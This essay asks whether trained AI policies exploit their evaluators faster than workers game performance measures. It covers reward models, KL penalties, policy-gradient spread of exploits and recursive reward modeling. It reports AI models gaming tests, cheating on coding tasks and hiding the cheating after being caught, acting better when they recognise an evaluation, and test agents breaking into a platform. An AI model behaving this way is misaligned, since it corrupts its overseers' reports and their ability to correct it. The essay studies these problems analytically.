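# Do Trained AI Policies Exploit Their Evaluators Faster Than Workers Game Performance Measures?

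## Performance measures, reward models and recursive evaluation

Gaming a performance measure means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. Employment office staff who are rated on the number of cases they handle can rush their interviews. If they are rated on job placements, they can concentrate on the applicants who are easiest to place and neglect those who most need help. Social scientists have documented such gaming in government offices, factories, schools and police forces since at least the 1950s.

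Developers who train AI models face a related problem. They score a model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely, but the scores only stand in for what the developers want. As Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed software tests for working code. Training can therefore produce high-scoring responses that the developers did not want. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

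*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. Developers train AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems, and repeat this for harder tasks. The arrangement resembles an organization in which managers judge subordinates with the help of other staff. Organizations have a long record of gaming, but predictions based on it may understate how quickly AI systems learn to exploit an evaluator during training.

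### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, arrived at his law through monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships with income had broken down by 1975, most severely for the measures that countries had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His 1975 paper, reprinted in Goodhart (1984) as *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with Britain's unhappy experience of the monetary control system it adopted in 1971. He later described the law as a "humorous,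 throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own wording is narrower. It concerns a correlation, such as the one between money and income, which fails once a government relies on it to steer the economy, because banks and households then change the behavior that produced it. This can happen without anyone cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, remark that people have since applied the law so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

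The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated his law in the 1970s, while writing about how governments evaluate social programs. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and "the more apt" to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it exists to monitor. One of his examples shows damage to both the indicator and the work it measures. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, which corrupted the administration of justice. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

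Goodhart's law describes a statistical regularity that breaks down when it is used for control, while Campbell's law describes the corruption of the process being measured. A measure can therefore fail in Goodhart's sense with little change in the work, whereas in Campbell's sense measurement makes the work worse.

Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's law specifies how quickly a measure fails. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "will tend to" collapse. Campbell linked the damage to how heavily people use the indicator, and admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He compared Chicago's elections with its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet he thought people were right to trust the census more, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while officials had until recently made little use of census data. If he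 was right, the strength of the incentive matters more than the number of safeguards, but the comparison doesn't show how long the corruption took.

### How a reward model trains a policy

Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, applied Goodhart's law to AI, arguing that most current AI methods work by optimizing metrics. When language models are trained, the metric is often itself a trained model. This training has two stages, with one model for each.

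The first stage produces the reward model, a model trained on human judgments to predict how people would rate a response. People see a prompt with two responses, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a model that gives every response a number, r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which response people would choose. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

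P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is one half. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring output to about 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

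The second stage trains the policy, which is the AI model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Much of the method's appeal is that people do not have to read each response, because reinforcement learning needs far more responses than anyone could grade by hand.

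Developers usually add a brake. In the standard recipe, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training maximizes

average reward − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the brake. The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gave a certain response to a prompt one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it every time. The divergence on that prompt is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the response gains less reward than λ times 6.9, the move does not pay.

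An evaluator is whatever assigns the score. It can be a reward model, a person, an AI judge, or some combination of these. An AI judge is a language model that scores responses, often criterion by criterion against a written rubric. Replacing human raters with AI judges makes scoring cheaper, but Wang and colleagues point out that it also changes what the policy is optimized toward, because the score now reflects one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

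Every evaluator makes mistakes, so it helps to separate two scores. The proxy score is the one that the policy or the worker is rewarded for. The gold score is a better and costlier measure of true quality, which developers use only to check the proxy score. Early in training, the two usually rise together. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its predictions are least reliable. Part of the problem is that developers fit the reward model to predict choices accurately, not to produce a good policy. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* treats this gap as a case of "objective mismatch".

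An exploit is a specific kind of response that the evaluator scores too highly. Overoptimization is continued training that raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls. Leike and colleagues reproduced a case from Atari games in which the experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose while the real game score, which served as the gold score, plummeted. The experimenters had picked their best reward model for the test, so poor model quality does not explain the result, but freezing the model may. Leike and colleagues report that developers could correct such loopholes by continuing to collect human feedback during training.

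A developer can combine the reward model with a program that checks answers and a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) grants that such combinations catch much obvious misconduct. But the policy still maximizes the combined score, including any errors that remain in it.

### Recursive reward modeling

Ordinary reward modeling needs people who can tell a good response from a bad one, but for some tasks nobody can do this unaided. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, a large corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects come late. Their remedy relies on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and they find some support for this in computer science. No known method quickly finds a round trip that visits every point of an arbitrary network exactly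 once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip.

Suppose a hospital wants a plan for moving its patient records to a new computer system. An AI system, A1, writes the plan, and A2 is the assistant.

1. Developers train A2 first. It receives simpler plans and names weaknesses in them. An evaluator scores each criticism by whether the weakness is real and how much it matters, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring criticisms more probable.
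2. A1 proposes a plan: copy all the records on Saturday night and shut down the old system on Sunday morning.
3. A2 points out the plan's worst weakness. If the copy turns out to be faulty on Monday, the hospital has nothing to go back to.
4. A person who might have missed this checks whether A2 is right, decides how serious the weakness is, and judges the plan accordingly, perhaps preferring a rival plan that keeps the old system running for a month.
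5. Developers fit a reward model to many such judgments and train A1 against it.

Once trained, A1 can help people judge a system that works on a harder task. (Leike and colleagues number the systems in the opposite order, giving the assistant the lower number.) Assistants could also help a person judge a novel by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop.

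The exchange between A1 and A2 can be written as a logical formula. Let φ(x, y) be true if plan x still passes after the person has considered objection y. A1 succeeds if it finds an x for which φ(x, y) is true for every y, and such a plan exists if ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). A2 succeeds if it finds a y for which φ(x, y) is false. Training only approaches this ideal, because real judgments are matters of degree and neither system plays perfectly.

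This procedure relies on two proxy scores. A1's reward depends on what the person concludes with A2's help, and A2 was itself trained on an evaluator's scores. A1 could therefore score well with plans whose faults A2 overlooks, and A2 could score well with objections that only sound serious. Leike and colleagues add that the assistants must together cover every aspect of the task, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. With each added level, people rely more on the assistants for the evaluation. The paper does not settle whether mistakes grow or shrink from one level to the next.

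### The manager and the evaluator

Leike and colleagues compared their scheme to a company, and most of the comparison fits. Each manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams, and raises or lowers those employees' salaries. The managers' own evaluations depend on how their teams perform, and so on up to the chief executive. In this comparison, A1 is an employee and A2 is something like an internal auditor.

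| Part | Manager and subordinate | Evaluator and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the work | Subordinate | Policy |
| Assigns the score | Manager, with help from other staff | Person, reward model, AI judge or a combination |
| Proxy score | Sales count, clearance rate, annual rating | Reward from the evaluator |
| Gold score | Audit or long-run results | Slower and more careful judgment |
| Effect of a high score | Pay and promotion | Similar responses become more probable |
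| Brake on gaming | Effort, conscience, fear of discovery | KL penalty |
| Repair | New measure or new rule | New judgments and a retrained evaluator |

The correspondence is weakest in the rows on effects and brakes. A worker wants the bonus, can foresee it, and can decide that a trick is not worth the trouble. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models that decision for people scored by a formula, such as one for consumer credit. Each person can inflate an input by an amount a, at a cost of (c/2)a². If the formula gives that input a weight of w, the best amount to inflate it by is w/c, which raises the score by w²/c. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples its effect on the score. A higher c reduces manipulation, and for a worker c would include the risk of getting caught.

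For a policy, the KL penalty takes the place of c, but it restrains gaming less precisely. It penalizes every departure from the starting policy, including honest improvement, and it barely penalizes an exploit that is close to the policy's usual responses.

Evaluators also differ in their incentives to ignore gaming. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. Managers whose own ratings depend on their teams have the same incentive. A reward model does not, although the company that trains it may have its own reasons to report good results.

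### Three meanings of "quickly"

How quickly training exploits an evaluator can be measured in exploits per month, in scored attempts before the exploit, or by comparing how long the exploit takes to appear with how long people take to notice it and repair the evaluator. The relevant moment in training is the onset, the step at which an exploit begins to spread and the proxy and gold scores separate.

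An invented example shows how much these meanings of "faster" can differ. A firm rates a salesman once a month, and in the sixth month he finds a way to inflate his figures. A policy receives scores on 1,000 responses at each training step, and a comparable exploit begins to spread at step 200, one day into the run. The policy is about 180 times faster in calendar time, but the salesman is more than 30,000 times faster in scored attempts, since he needed six and the policy needed 200,000. If the firm revises its measures once a year and the developers retrain their reward model every two days, each exploit arrives halfway through the repair cycle, and neither is faster relative to that cycle.

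There are three positions on whether organizational evidence understates how fast trained policies exploit their evaluators, and settling one need not settle the others. The first is that training exploits evaluators faster than workers game measures because it tries vastly more responses against the evaluator, so the organizational record makes recursive reward modeling look safer than it is. The second is that workers are better at gaming measures because they understand what a measure is for, who checks it and what the checkers tend to miss. The third is that the organizational record shows which measures people game and how, but not how fast a trained policy would do the same.

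## The case that trained policies exploit evaluators faster than workers game measures

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, accept that people optimized metrics long before AI existed, but they call AI "particularly efficient (even too efficient!)" at it. An employer may collect a statistic for years before attaching a bonus to it, whereas training targets the measure from the first step. Thomas and Uminsky therefore expect AI to heighten the risks that come with any target.

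Their evidence does not test the "efficient" part of the claim, because none of their cases compares how long a person and a trained model take to find a trick. Most of the cases involve people gaming a metric or an algorithm. For example, English hospitals put stretchers in hallways and called them "beds", and essay-grading software gave good scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words.

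In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a different argument, based on how much information the policy and the reward model can each get. A policy can get unlimited information from its reward model, because the reward model scores every response it produces. Some of those scores are wrong in the developers' view, but training uses them anyway. But the reward model's information about what people want comes from human judgments, and at least for the hard cases, only people can provide more.

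Suppose, hypothetically, that people compare 50,000 pairs of responses to train a reward model. Each choice supplies at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer, so the reward model gets at most 50,000 bits from the comparisons. A policy that receives 1,000 scores at each of 1,000 training steps gets a million scores. Even if each score shows only whether a response beat the average, together they can provide up to a million bits about the reward model. The scores contain no information about people beyond what the reward model learned from the comparisons and its earlier training. The rest of the information is about the reward model itself, including its errors.

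Millidge adds that longer and more open-ended tasks offer more exploits than people can fix by hand, while the optimization power behind training grows exponentially. But he concedes that if checking an answer is easier than producing one, as recursive reward modeling also assumes, the reward model may learn more from a human label than the policy learns from a score. He thinks evaluators that train against the policy will probably hold up in the short term, and that the amount of optimization at which they must fail may be very far off. His argument is therefore mainly about where training ends up. How quickly it gets there depends on how many scores the policy receives in a day and how much each score changes it.

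### How a score changes the policy

Developers usually train language models with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy using only its own sampled responses and their scores. A common version, GRPO, works like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, say eight.
2. The evaluator gives each response a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. In a group that averages 0.6, a response with a score of 0.9 gets +0.3 and one with a score of 0.2 gets −0.4.
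4. It adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with positive numbers become more probable and responses with negative numbers less probable.
5. The adjusted policy writes new responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, the parameters move in the direction

average of (score − group average) × ∇ log π(response | prompt),

where π is the probability that the policy gives the response, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The evaluator contributes only the score, which is a plain number.

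In most language-model training, the gradient runs through the policy, and the evaluator is a black box that takes in text and returns a number. The policy does not trace the reward model's internal calculations to a weak point, as people often imagine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about this confusion and explains that the method also works in physical systems, where nobody can differentiate the reward, because it treats the evaluator as a black box. A human rater could fill the same role. In this respect, the policy resembles a salesman who learns his rating but not how his manager arrived at it.

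An exploit needs no special treatment to spread. It only has to occur in responses that score above average. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how fast this happens. Let s measure how much of some trait a response has, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the response's probability. Then

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

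the covariance between the two. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait from one generation to the next. If an exploit appears in a share p of responses and a step multiplies its probability by 1.1, its share grows by 0.1 × p.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt mentioned another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The formula closely tracked the change. Each run scored 12,800 responses, from 100 updates with 16 questions per update and 8 responses per question.

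The reward was accurate here, so the experiment shows how a bad habit spreads, not how training exploits a faulty evaluator. But a worker rated once a month would need more than a thousand years to collect 12,800 ratings, so the policy's advantage is again in calendar time, not in scored attempts.

### Differentiating through the evaluator

Developers of image generators can train a model directly on the evaluator's derivatives if the evaluator is a neural network that takes the image as input. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in a series of small steps, often about 50, and each step has a derivative. A developer can therefore compute how the score would change with every pixel and trace that back through the steps to the model's parameters. This is harder with text, because a language model picks one whole word or word fragment at a time, and a word can't be changed by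 a small amount.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a method they call DRaFT to train an image generator on the names of 45 common animals. The reward came from a model that rates the beauty of images from 1 to 10. DRaFT raised this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method that needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. With DRaFT and its variants, the images improved at first, but then the models collapsed into producing very similar high-scoring ones.

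*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents AlignProp, a method that was about 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO. AlignProp reached a given preference score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through every step of image generation, the model collapsed within two training epochs and drew the same image for every prompt. They avoided this by differentiating through a random number of steps.

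These experiments measure how fast a method raises the proxy score, which can rise without any exploit. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, trained three image generators with reward backpropagation for 250 to 300 iterations. The training score rose, and so did scores from four other models held out of training. Those four models are also learned evaluators, so they provide an imperfect gold score, but the results show no early divergence between the proxy score and quality.

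In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) compared a policy gradient with differentiation through the evaluator, using the same reward and budget. They trained a fast image generator to match a slower one and measured its output with FID, a distance between generated and real images on which lower is better. The policy gradient reached 18.84 and differentiation 21.72 with one reward, and 18.60 and 19.76 with another. They argue that differentiation follows the evaluator's slope exactly, even where that raises the score without improving the image, while a policy gradient follows it only on average and with random noise. The two runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this cause. The policy gradient was not immune either, since its reward kept rising after image quality had leveled off.

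The 200-fold and 25-fold figures are thus poor evidence about language models. They show how much faster optimization is with access to the evaluator's internals, which the policy gradients used on language models don't use.

### From one response in 10,000 to half of them

Policy-gradient training can still spread an exploit quickly. Suppose an exploit appears in 1 of 10,000 responses, and each training step adds 0.1 to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds start at ln(1/9,999), or −9.21, and reach zero after 9.21/0.1, or about 92 steps, when the exploit appears in half of all responses. Its share is about 1 percent at step 46, 9 percent at step 69 and 91 percent at step 115, so someone reading a sample of the responses would notice little for most of the first 92 steps.

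The assumed constant of 0.1 means that each step multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor, about 1.105, however rare the exploit is. A natural gradient has this effect because it measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the continuous form of this rule, the replicator equation, and describes it as a simplification that is easy to solve, not as the path that ordinary policy-gradient updates take.

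The ordinary gradient starts far more slowly. Take the simplest softmax policy, which chooses between the exploit and everything else, and whose one adjustable parameter is the log-odds, z. If the exploit scores Δ higher than the other responses, the average score is a constant plus pΔ. Its slope with respect to z is Δ × p(1 − p), so a step with learning rate η adds

η × Δ × p(1 − p)

to the log-odds. Set η × Δ to 0.1, to match the first calculation. At p = 1/10,000 the first step adds about 0.00001 where the multiplicative update adds 0.1. A response that almost never occurs has almost no effect on the average score, so the slope there is nearly flat. Adding up the steps gives about 100,000 before the exploit fills half of the responses, and half of them pass while its frequency climbs from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

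| Starting frequency of the exploit | Steps to half, multiplicative update | Steps to half, plain softmax update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | about 130 |
| 1 in 100 | 46 | about 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 138 | about 10,000,000 |

An exploit that is a hundred times rarer takes 46 extra steps to learn under the first rule and a hundred times as many steps under the second. Real training follows neither rule exactly. Optimizers tend to enlarge small gradients, which probably moves training toward the first rule. Adjusting a neural network for one response also changes its other responses.

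Both calculations also average over every response the policy could give, whereas real training uses only a sample. With 1,000 responses per step, the exploit in the example would at first turn up about once every ten steps, and an exploit too rare to turn up may never spread. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this problem. Starting probabilities therefore matter a great deal, an effect that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explore under the name "rich-get-richer dynamics". The argument for speed is strongest for exploits that the starting policy already produces occasionally, and only measuring the onset of exploits in real runs can show how many steps they take.

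### What holds workers back

The view also holds that a policy lacks several things that slow workers down: scruple, fatigue, fear of dismissal and other duties.

The evidence that scruples restrain people is mixed even for workers. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under intense pressure to sell more products to each customer, opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent. In several American states, teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores. But other teachers did not cheat, which suggests that scruples restrain some people. A policy gradient contains nothing like reluctance, although a policy's earlier training can make an exploit rare at first. By the arithmetic above, making the exploit a hundred times rarer could delay it by 46 steps or by millions. Millidge himself finds it somewhat impressive that current models cheat as little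 as they do. The claim that a policy has no equivalent of scruples is an argument that these experiments have not tested directly.

Software does not tire as workers do. Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran 400 updates on 3,200 generated images in about four hours on a single graphics processor. But as training concentrates probability on a few high-scoring responses, the policy produces fewer unusual ones, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of collapse in exploration among the method's limitations. A policy that has settled on one exploit may therefore be slow to find another.

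Fear of dismissal discourages gaming if managers dismiss people for cheating, but encourages it if they dismiss people for low scores. Thomas and Uminsky describe English health targets of the 2000s that came with what two researchers called "an element of terror". Official figures showed 90 percent of emergency patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky also note that teachers who do not cheat can lose their jobs, because their pupils' scores seem to fall back to ordinary levels. These cases, collected by the view's own supporters, undercut the claim that fear of dismissal restrains workers from gaming measures.

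A policy can face similar pressure, even though it has no job to lose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Millidge partly blames the setup, because the task was impossible with the files the agents had, so they could score only by cheating.

Other duties presumably leave workers less time to look for loopholes, while a policy in training does nothing but produce responses for scoring. This is plausible, but none of the work above measures it. Developers can give a policy something like other duties by scoring more aspects of its work. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image models trained on a single test of prompt-following often took shortcuts, such as simplified compositions and missing backgrounds, and that such exploits can emerge very early. Tighkhorshid and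 colleagues found that combining several evaluators reduced the problem without removing it. Varied work may also have the opposite effect. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes the policy more likely to come to reason about how to get reward in general, a habit that would carry over from one evaluator to the next. This hypothesis comes from a mathematical model rather than from observing a trained system.

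Developers can control the KL penalty, which slows optimization. In the image experiments of *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, the penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar exploits once they reached similar scores.

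## The case that workers are better at gaming than trained policies

In policy-gradient training, the evaluator provides only a score. A worker can also learn from everything surrounding the score, and on the opposing view this helps more than thousands of extra attempts.

In 2020 a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles, Lazare Simmons, got 50 percent on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform that more than 20,000 schools used. As Fox Business reported in *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, he told his mother that the mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted his work. Over the next few days she studied the correct answers, which the platform displayed after each assignment, and concluded that software was scanning for keywords. Lazare began writing two long sentences followed by a jumble of keywords, and his marks rose to 100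 percent.

The family needed only a few scored assignments to infer from the delay that a machine was grading, and from the displayed answers what it was checking for. If a policy had been in Lazare's place, its training program would have received only the 50 percent score.

This is one anecdote, though, and it became news because the trick worked. The grader was also crude, giving full marks for a single keyword on some questions and partial credit for each keyword on others. A policy would probably exploit partial credit quickly, because ordinary answers already contain some keywords and those with more of them would score higher. The family's advantage over a policy would be larger for an exploit that ordinary answers never come close to using.

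People can game a measure before anyone has scored them on it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites work by Banerjee and colleagues on a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16 percent to look poorer.

Björkegren and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate knowing a measure from practicing against it. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones. Each week the app offered a payment, for example up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from someone's phone use that they were a high earner. The researchers had fitted the guessing rules to ordinary phone use, and they varied how much they told participants about the rules. Telling participants the rules lowered the accuracy of standard rules by 23 percent on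 average. Participants had one scored attempt a week whether or not they knew the rule, so the difference came from knowledge.

Participants also responded most where their behavior was easiest to change. For each cent offered per text message, they sent about 25 more texts, but for each cent offered per person called during working hours, they called only about half a person more. This fits Hennessy and Goodhart's model, which predicts more manipulation where manipulation is easier. Participants did not need thousands of trials to learn that texting was easy.

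The 23 percent figure needs some care because, before any gaming, the phone data explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, so some of these rules had little accuracy to lose. The researchers had also held focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behavior, and then discussed such methods with every participant. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people use a trick they already know, not how long they take to discover one.

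### Colleagues, concealment and outside aims

Many workers learn from others how to game performance measures. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation became common among users of phone-based loans as they learned which behavior raised their credit limits. A quick search found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score".

Copies of a policy share what they learn even more completely, because they all have the same parameters and an update based on one response changes how every copy responds at the next step. But a colleague can explain why a trick works, and the explanation remains useful after the measure changes. A parameter update makes certain responses more probable, and whether that helps with a different evaluator depends on how the policy generalizes.

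Workers also hide what they do. Björkegren and colleagues cite Camacho and Conover's study of a Colombian welfare program in which local officials learned the eligibility formula. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget, and there were stories of people hiding their assets or "borrowing and lending children". Managers in an American job-training program similarly used inside knowledge to choose which results to report and when.

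People can also use a trick sparingly. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes a student who gamed Edgenuity "only when I was completely clueless". Whether it comes from scruple or caution, this restraint makes the gaming hard to spot. Simple policy-gradient training doesn't limit an exploit this way, and one that has spread to 90 percent of responses is easy to find.

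However, training can produce concealment without intent. If a monitor lowers the score of visible cheating, the cheating that survives is what the monitor misses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the AI race, gives a possible example in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. One user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, cheated on coding tasks, apologized when caught, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. This is one person's account and does not establish what caused the behavior. Workers still have the advantage that they can prepare for a check that nobody has carried out yet.

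Finally, a worker wants things outside the job, such as money, free time or a better position elsewhere, which gives him a reason to look for loopholes in any measure, including new ones. Policy gradients can reinforce an exploit without any such motive, so a policy that has learned to exploit one evaluator won't necessarily look for weaknesses in the next. This contrast is weaker for newer models, some of which reason about how they are scored. MIRI cites tests by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which models recognized an evaluation and behaved better as a result. The contrast still holds for policies that don't reason this way, including the image generators and small language models in the experiments above.

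### A limited distance from human text

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, and the KL penalty then discourages reinforcement learning from moving it far from there. Suppose a developer imposes a strict limit of 2 nats on some prompt. If an exploit starts as a share p of the responses, its share q after training must satisfy

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 2.

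The left side is the smallest divergence that can change the exploit's probability from p to q. The divergence reaches this minimum when all other responses keep their relative proportions.

| Starting frequency of the exploit | Largest possible share within 2 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 58 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18 percent |

A salesman has no such ceiling. Once he learns a trick, he can use it on every sale the next day.

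But the ceiling falls slowly as exploits get rarer, and one that is 10,000 times rarer can still reach almost a third of the share. The standard recipe also uses a penalty rather than a limit, which a large enough reward can outweigh and a developer can reduce or remove. Human writing includes many accounts of cheating, such as news stories about Edgenuity, so a starting policy may already produce familiar tricks occasionally. The restriction matters most for exploits unlike anything people have written about.

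### What developers can see and control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more power over an AI system than anyone has over a person. They write that parents and teachers are "poking and prodding at the human brain's learning algorithms from the outside". Developers, by contrast, can inspect and adjust every parameter, control all of the system's input, and choose its rewards. They can also erase its memory of a test and repeat it. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

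The economist Robin Hanson (2019) writes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that human agents are harder to manage when they can hide information and actions, when results are noisy, when they are unusual and hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. Developers can lessen several of these problems by recording every response, averaging over many attempts to reduce noise, and comparing one copy of a policy with another.

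Suppose a developer saves a copy of the policy every 50 training steps. At step 400, an auditor finds that the policy passes software tests by editing them. The developer searches the log, finds that this first happened at step 170, and goes back to the copy from step 150. She corrects the evaluator and trains again from there with the same prompts. An employer who discovers in December that salespeople have been inflating their figures since March can't return them to how they were in February.

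A developer who keeps the same log can have such control and not use it. The earlier exploit starts in 1 of 10,000 responses and spreads by the multiplicative update. With 1,000 responses per step, the log holds about 46,000 responses by step 46, and about 100 of them contain the exploit. Someone who reads 20 random responses per step will have seen about two of those. To catch the exploit early, the developer has to read many more responses or use software that recognizes it.

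Byrnes makes a similar objection about the larger danger of AI systems escaping human control, saying that there could be an easy technical solution that people don't use. Edgenuity's teachers could review answers and override the software's marks, but apparently they seldom did. Millidge saw practically no monitoring in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although the agents discussed their hacks in fairly plain English. Such cases don't refute the argument from control as a claim about what developers could do, but they count against using it to predict what developers will do under time and cost pressure.

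MIRI's memo offers a different kind of counterexample. In 2025 xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that adjusting the instructions had not worked and blamed the underlying model. The case shows that a developer with full access can still struggle to correct a behavior it can plainly see, although it does not involve gaming an evaluator.

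Belrose and Pope also argue that training would remove a secret plan, because the parts of the network that support it could do something more useful for the score. This argument may hold for hidden aims that lower the score, but it doesn't apply to exploits, which training strengthens because they raise the score.

Some of these powers also depend on the kind of system. Byrnes notes that a system which keeps learning after each test is no longer the system the developer tested. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, and recursive reward modeling relies on a similar hope. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin (2023) replies to Belrose and Pope that success in overseeing weaker systems is little evidence about stronger ones. His objection is mainly about systems more capable than people, so it weakens the argument less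 where people can still judge the work.

### Training as selective breeding

Some defenders of this optimistic view compare training with the breeding of dogs. In breeding, unlike in evolution, people chose which dogs reproduced and in what surroundings. Over roughly 10,000 years this produced animals that are calmer around people than wolves are, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Gradient descent should do better, because it adjusts all of a model's parameters in response to each batch of examples, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear.

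Developers also control more of the incentive than employers do. An employer chooses the bonus but not what the worker enjoys, and money from cheating is as good to the worker as any other money. Developers choose the whole reward, so they can make an exploit worthless to the policy once they recognize it.

People who bred dogs for flat faces, though, also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A developer controls which responses score well, much as a breeder controls which animals reproduce, but neither controls everything that comes with the chosen trait. Gradient descent is more precise than breeding, but that doesn't help here, because it follows an evaluator's mistakes as efficiently as its correct judgments. The comparison with breeding is a good argument that developers can remove an exploit they have found, but a weak one that they will find it.

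### Why the organizational record might overstate the danger

Workers in the organizational record understood how they were measured, and their managers saw only part of what they did. On this view, a trained policy has much less of the understanding that lets workers game a measure, and its developer can see much more of what it does. Both differences should make gaming rarer or easier to stop, so the organizational record would overstate the danger from trained policies or, at worst, reflect it accurately.

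Hanson adds that greater intelligence need not make matters worse. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and the losses in their models are typically modest. He concludes that anyone who expects AI agents to be radically different must explain why. One possible reason is that these models generally assume the employer knows what an agent might do, even if she cannot observe what it does, whereas a developer often discovers an exploit only when the policy uses it.

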